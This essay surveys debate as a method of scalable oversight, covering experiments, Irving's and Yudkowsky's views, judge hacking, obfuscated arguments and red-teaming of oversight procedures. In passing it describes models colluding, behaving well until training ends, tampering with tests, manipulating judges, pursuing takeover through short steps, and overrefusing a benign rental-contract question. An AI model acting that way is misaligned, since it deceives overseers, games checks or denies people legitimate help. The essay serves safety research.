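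Training can't reinforce something the critic never does. With eight attempts on each of 1,000 wrong solutions, a critic that names the error 1 per cent of the time will do so about 80 times. If it names the error once in a million attempts, the chance that it will do so even once is less than 1 per cent. Buhl and colleagues therefore include guarantees about exploration among the conditions for debate to work. The Gemini experiment also used one model for both roles. Two copies of a more capable model might be able to collude without communicating, since each could predict what the other would do.

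So far, experimenters have had to introduce the deception deliberately. Kenton and colleagues' proposer soon learned to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, while Brown and colleagues found that a fault confined to health questions faded slowly. An instruction to lie is probably easier to train away than a model's own aims, because the model has no reason to protect the instruction. A model with its own aims might realise that training would change them, and behave well until training ended. Its accuracy during training would then look the same as in a successful experiment.

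Geoffrey Irving is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation that works on aligning superhuman AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that current models cheat in small ways but have not tried to take over the world, perhaps only because they are not capable of it. He saw no strong argument that a slightly misaligned model would hold back once it realised that a much more harmful plan could succeed.

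Irving's interviewer raised an argument from Rohin Shah, one of the researchers on the Gemini experiment, that models will not learn to attempt a takeover because developers mostly train them on tasks that would take a week or at most a month, which is too short for a takeover to work. Irving called this completely wrong, because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. A debater could likewise let one flawed result pass in a short debate as part of a longer plan.

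Current models also use poor strategy when they debate honestly. Irving said that when models argue, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens of points. More capable critics might expose lies that today's critics miss, and extra rounds, which added little in most experiments, might become useful. Existing results don't show whether greater skill would help the honest or the dishonest side more.

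### Questions without an answer key

Programs can check whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests. Kenton and colleagues call tasks that can be checked this way crisp, and tasks such as judging the quality of writing fuzzy. They argue that nearly every task is partly fuzzy. Code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain, or it can pass because the AI agent that wrote it tampered with the tests.

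The second possibility is their main reason for wanting debate. They fear that repeatedly rewarding a model for getting around what its user meant will teach it a general habit of acting as though the ends justify the means. A critic that exposed the tampering would remove the reward. But their experiment did not test this, because the judge only had to decide whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

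In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments, written for someone who does not understand the science. The differences between such a report and a mathematical solution could affect the debate as well as the scoring. A critic can refute a proof by finding one false step, but a research plan can be good despite several faults, and a critic can nearly always find a valid objection to it. The judge must then decide how much each fault matters. The Gemini critic already quibbled about the wording of correct solutions, and such quibbles would be harder to dismiss in a debate about a plan.

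It is unclear what accuracy means for value judgements. Two people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how much privacy to give up for safety. Researchers could count a verdict as correct if it matches what most people would say, or what they would say after careful thought, but these standards can conflict. If a debate changes a judge's mind, researchers have no answer key to tell them whether the judge's view improved or the judge was manipulated.

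Researchers can still get closer to these tasks, as Rahman and colleagues did with COVID-19 claims and Yudelson and colleagues did with audits of safety research. Kenton and colleagues suggest training small models on fuzzy tasks with a small judge, while keeping a more powerful model out of the training as a proxy for the truth. Researchers could then look for reward hacking where no answer key exists.

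The proxy would have to make different mistakes from the training judge. If both overrated confident writing, for example, debaters that learned to write confidently would appear to have improved. Some fuzzy questions also get answers later, such as which of two experiments will give a clear result. Researchers could hold debates before the experiments and score them afterwards, although this would be slow.

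Good behaviour on one kind of task may also fail to carry over to another. Irving recalled that Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022 that mostly answered factual questions, had learned to avoid racist statements. After the team trained it on some poetry, it would write racist poems. When his interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better, Irving agreed that they might but did not want to rely on it. He said that the much newer Claude Fable had refused to help with his rental contract, apparently misclassifying his question as a cyberattack. These are anecdotes, but they are a reason to test separately whether a proposer trained to be honest in mathematics is also honest about policy.

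### The experimenters' own caveats, and the reply that the analogy is close

In OpenAI's 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, without debate, hoping the strong models would learn the intended task and not copy the weaker models' mistakes. They described two ways their setup differed from supervising superhuman AI.

One concern is that a superhuman model could easily learn to reproduce human errors, because it will have learned from a vast amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting them. A small model's errors may be harder for today's strong models to imitate. Another concern is that the training text of today's models already contains many examples of people doing the tasks that researchers use as tests, so weak labels may only have to bring out an ability that the text has demonstrated. Superhuman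 abilities might be harder to bring out, because no such examples exist.

Both differences could matter for debate. The Gemini proposer had to learn through training what convinced its judge, whereas a model with detailed knowledge of human error might know from the start which bad arguments people tend to believe. Critics today can draw on the many ways people have explained mistakes in algebra and code, but there may be no ready-made way to explain a mistake in work that no person could have done.

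Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow range of tasks. Apart from that, they think the most pressing problem is perhaps the critic's attempts to hack the judge. A word limit restrained these attempts, but it may also have kept out substantive objections. The paper's comparison with human oversight covers only slightly superhuman AI.

One objection is that a weak model is a poor substitute for a human judge. The reply is a prediction that each generation of models will judge the training of the next. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and people cannot read fast enough to reward such attempts themselves. They would instead design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

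If this prediction is right, the judge in training doesn't have to make the same mistakes as people, and the gap between judge and debaters might stay at about one generation. The doubts about strategy and fuzzy tasks remain. Some of the doubts about human judges also remain, because the people who audit the results would be checking work they could not have judged unaided.

Each generation's errors could also affect the next. Irving imagines a perfect superintelligent model travelling back in time to supervise its own training. He says this would go well, but in reality the weaker model has to come first, and nobody knows whether that order works. Early models that are close enough to good behaviour might get closer still by supervising themselves, but if they cheat a little, each round might make the cheating worse.

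Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than other remedies for reward hacking to keep up as models improve, because the critic is the same model as the proposer and improves along with it. Irving's co-author Paul Christiano expects work of this general kind, such as fixing reward hacks and building better graders, to help for only the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary of their interview (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

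### Yudkowsky and Irving on the limits of a judge

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they first took turns stating beliefs and held up a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superhuman AI was "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions" and of anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

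In a 2021 comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that produces sentences for a human judge to rate from 1 to 100. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved in competition with human persuaders, so he expected it to withstand roughly as much persuasion as other people can produce. He argued that a system whose sentences earn higher ratings than a person's must be searching harder for high ratings than a person does. If it searches hard enough, it will find sentences that score well because they defeat the judge's ability to evaluate them.

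He expressed this with a simple model. Let *V* be the true value of a sentence and *D* the error in its rating, so that the rating is *U* = *V* + *D*. If *V* and *D* are independent and follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected true value of a sentence with rating *u* is:

expected *V* = *u* × variance of *V* ÷ (variance of *V* + variance of *D*)

If the true value and the error both have a variance of 1, a sentence with a rating of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. If the error's variance is 10 instead, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected true value of only 1. In the second case, the top-rated sentences are much worse than their ratings suggest, but they are still better than average, and searching harder still helps.

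Errors are dangerous when they are much larger for some kinds of sentence than for others, because a search for high ratings tends to find those kinds. Yudkowsky's example was an early search engine that looked for omelette recipes by counting how often a page used the word "omelet". This worked until spammers filled their pages with the word.

Suppose one argument in 1,000 fools the judge completely and always gets the highest rating. A small experiment might miss this problem because it might not include any such argument.

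| Arguments the debater can choose from | Chance that at least one fools the judge (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9 |

This judge would appear reliable on 99 per cent of questions in an experiment that picks the best of ten arguments, but a stronger search for arguments would fool it nearly every time.

Ngo agreed and said the argument was one reason to be interested in debate, which might help people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. He expected debate to fail eventually but hoped it would first help researchers find a more scalable method, though he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Another commenter suggested having people judge single steps without seeing the rest of the argument, as one might check a proof line by line. A complicated proof can consist of simple steps, so the judge would be harder to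 overwhelm. Obfuscated arguments are a major obstacle to extending this approach beyond proofs.

Yudkowsky's imagined system also resembles consultancy more than debate, because it has no opponent. An opponent who pointed out the tricks would reduce the error *D*, so the objection depends largely on whether the opponent could keep doing so as both sides searched harder. The experiments by Zhou and Wang fit his account of an unopposed system, while the Gemini experiment suggests that an opponent can either protect the judge or hack it, depending on the rules.

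For human judges, the evidence is less alarming so far. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had an advantage over expert persuaders, but this came mainly from speed and volume. It doesn't require the kind of argument Yudkowsky fears, one that defeats people in a way they can't understand. However, the experiments used existing systems, and his prediction concerns a much stronger search.

Irving shares much of the worry. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects a phase shift between human-level and superhuman AI, and that all the available data come from before it. In his example, a Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns bad moves that beat this opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. Debate deals with part of this problem, since the critic can improve alongside the proposer. But debaters learn from a judge that can make mistakes, unlike the scoring rule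 in Go.

Irving also said that none of the methods in use is certain to work at scale, and that AI development should already have slowed down, but he is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky about what research could achieve. Resolution plans to study mathematical models of superhuman systems and run small experiments that reproduce an obstacle expected later. Irving hopes to show developers that one algorithm overcomes the obstacle and another does not, first in a simple setting and then on their own systems.

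Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote that we can be nearly certain a strong enough search will break a human judge, even without knowing how. His argument doesn't establish how strong the search would have to be, so a protocol might remain useful for some time before it failed. Ngo's hope depends on how long that would be. Experiments with today's debaters can't measure this, because they show only that particular judges withstood particular amounts of optimisation.

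### How much a success or a failure should count

Arcadia Alignment describes a positive result from best-of-N sampling as necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work. The group also began with checkable tasks because if debate training doesn't help there, "it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". Both claims treat the experiment as an easier version of the real problem. On that view, failure in the experiment is strong evidence that debate training will fail on the real problem, while success is only weak evidence that it will work.

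Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds that debate works = old odds × (chance of the result if debate works ÷ chance of the result if it doesn't)

Suppose someone starts out 30 per cent confident that debate would work for superhuman AI. The table uses invented figures for two kinds of experiment.

| | Chance of success if debate works (%) | Chance of success if it doesn't (%) | Confidence after a success (%) | Confidence after a failure (%) |
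|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run test | 90 | 60 | 39 | 10 |
| Test that often fails for unrelated reasons | 50 | 35 | 38 | 25 |

In the first row, a failure changes the person's confidence much more than a success does. In the second row, a failure changes it less than a success does, because even a good method would fail half the time.

Many early debate experiments seem closer to the second row. Disappointing results from 2022, 2023 and February 2026 were each followed by positive ones after researchers hid the text, used different debaters or changed the format.

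Another possible cause of failure in Arcadia Alignment's experiments is that the critics could not reason privately. They often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before settling on a real one, and by then the judge was very suspicious of them. A failure caused by this would be little evidence of how a critic that could think first would perform.

It is also doubtful that debate's failure on checkable tasks almost guarantees its failure on fuzzy ones. Checkable tasks are said to give debate its best chance because their errors have definite locations and a judge can confirm them, but a judge can often solve such problems alone, which leaves debate less to add. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found clear gains only when a text was hidden from the judge, and someone assessing a long policy report may be closer to that situation.

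Whether debate's failure in an experiment carries over to other tasks depends on why it failed. If the judge was already good at the task, debate might still help on a task at which the judge is poor. If the judge made mistakes in formal logic, as happened in many of the failed debates that Kenton and colleagues read, the failure might not carry over to tasks that involve little formal logic. If the critic won by rhetoric, the failure probably would carry over to fuzzy tasks, since they give the judge fewer ways to check what the critic says. A direct test would use the same debaters and judge on the original tasks and on fuzzy ones, with expert verdicts as the answers to the fuzzy questions.

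An experiment can also give reassuring results because it failed to detect a problem. Irving has argued that experiments since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect them. If a problem affected 2 per cent of debates, an experiment with 28 questions would have only a 43 per cent chance of including even one case, and the researchers would still have to recognise it. Models that lose track of the argument after a few turns may also be unable to construct obfuscated arguments. Irving hopes for more experiments with human participants, and for sets of questions designed to expose the problem.

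### Attacking the whole oversight procedure

One partial remedy is to stop relying on the debaters to find the best attacks. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that developers test an oversight method by having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, build AI systems that behave badly without the method detecting it. The team may change the model itself and targets the whole procedure, including the judge and the rules, whereas ordinary red-teamers look for inputs that make one particular model misbehave.

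Applied to debate, such a test might go as follows:

1. The developers fix the debate rules, the judge and the training method.
2. The red team receives a set of questions with known answers. It may choose the debaters' instructions, train them in advance to collude or hold back, and tell them the right answers.
3. The developers run their procedure without access to the answer key.
4. Independent evaluators use the key to count how many wrong answers the procedure accepted.
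5. The developers repair the weakness, and the red team tries again on new questions.

Using human debaters most directly addresses the premise about strategy, because people supply the planning that present models lack. Telling a debater the right answer also imitates one advantage of a superhuman system, which might know the truth when the judge doesn't. Such a debater can look for the most convincing falsehood without being misled itself.

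In the early human debates about physics, debaters who were trying to win found obfuscated arguments. According to Irving, later experiments were too weak to detect this obstacle.

Red teams still need questions with known answers, so they leave the premise about fuzzy tasks largely untested. They can also find only the attacks that people and existing models can find, and Yudkowsky's objection is about attacks beyond those. A successful attack shows that a procedure is unsafe in at least one case. If every attack fails, developers learn how much effort the procedure can withstand, which is useful only if they can estimate how much harder a superhuman debater would try.
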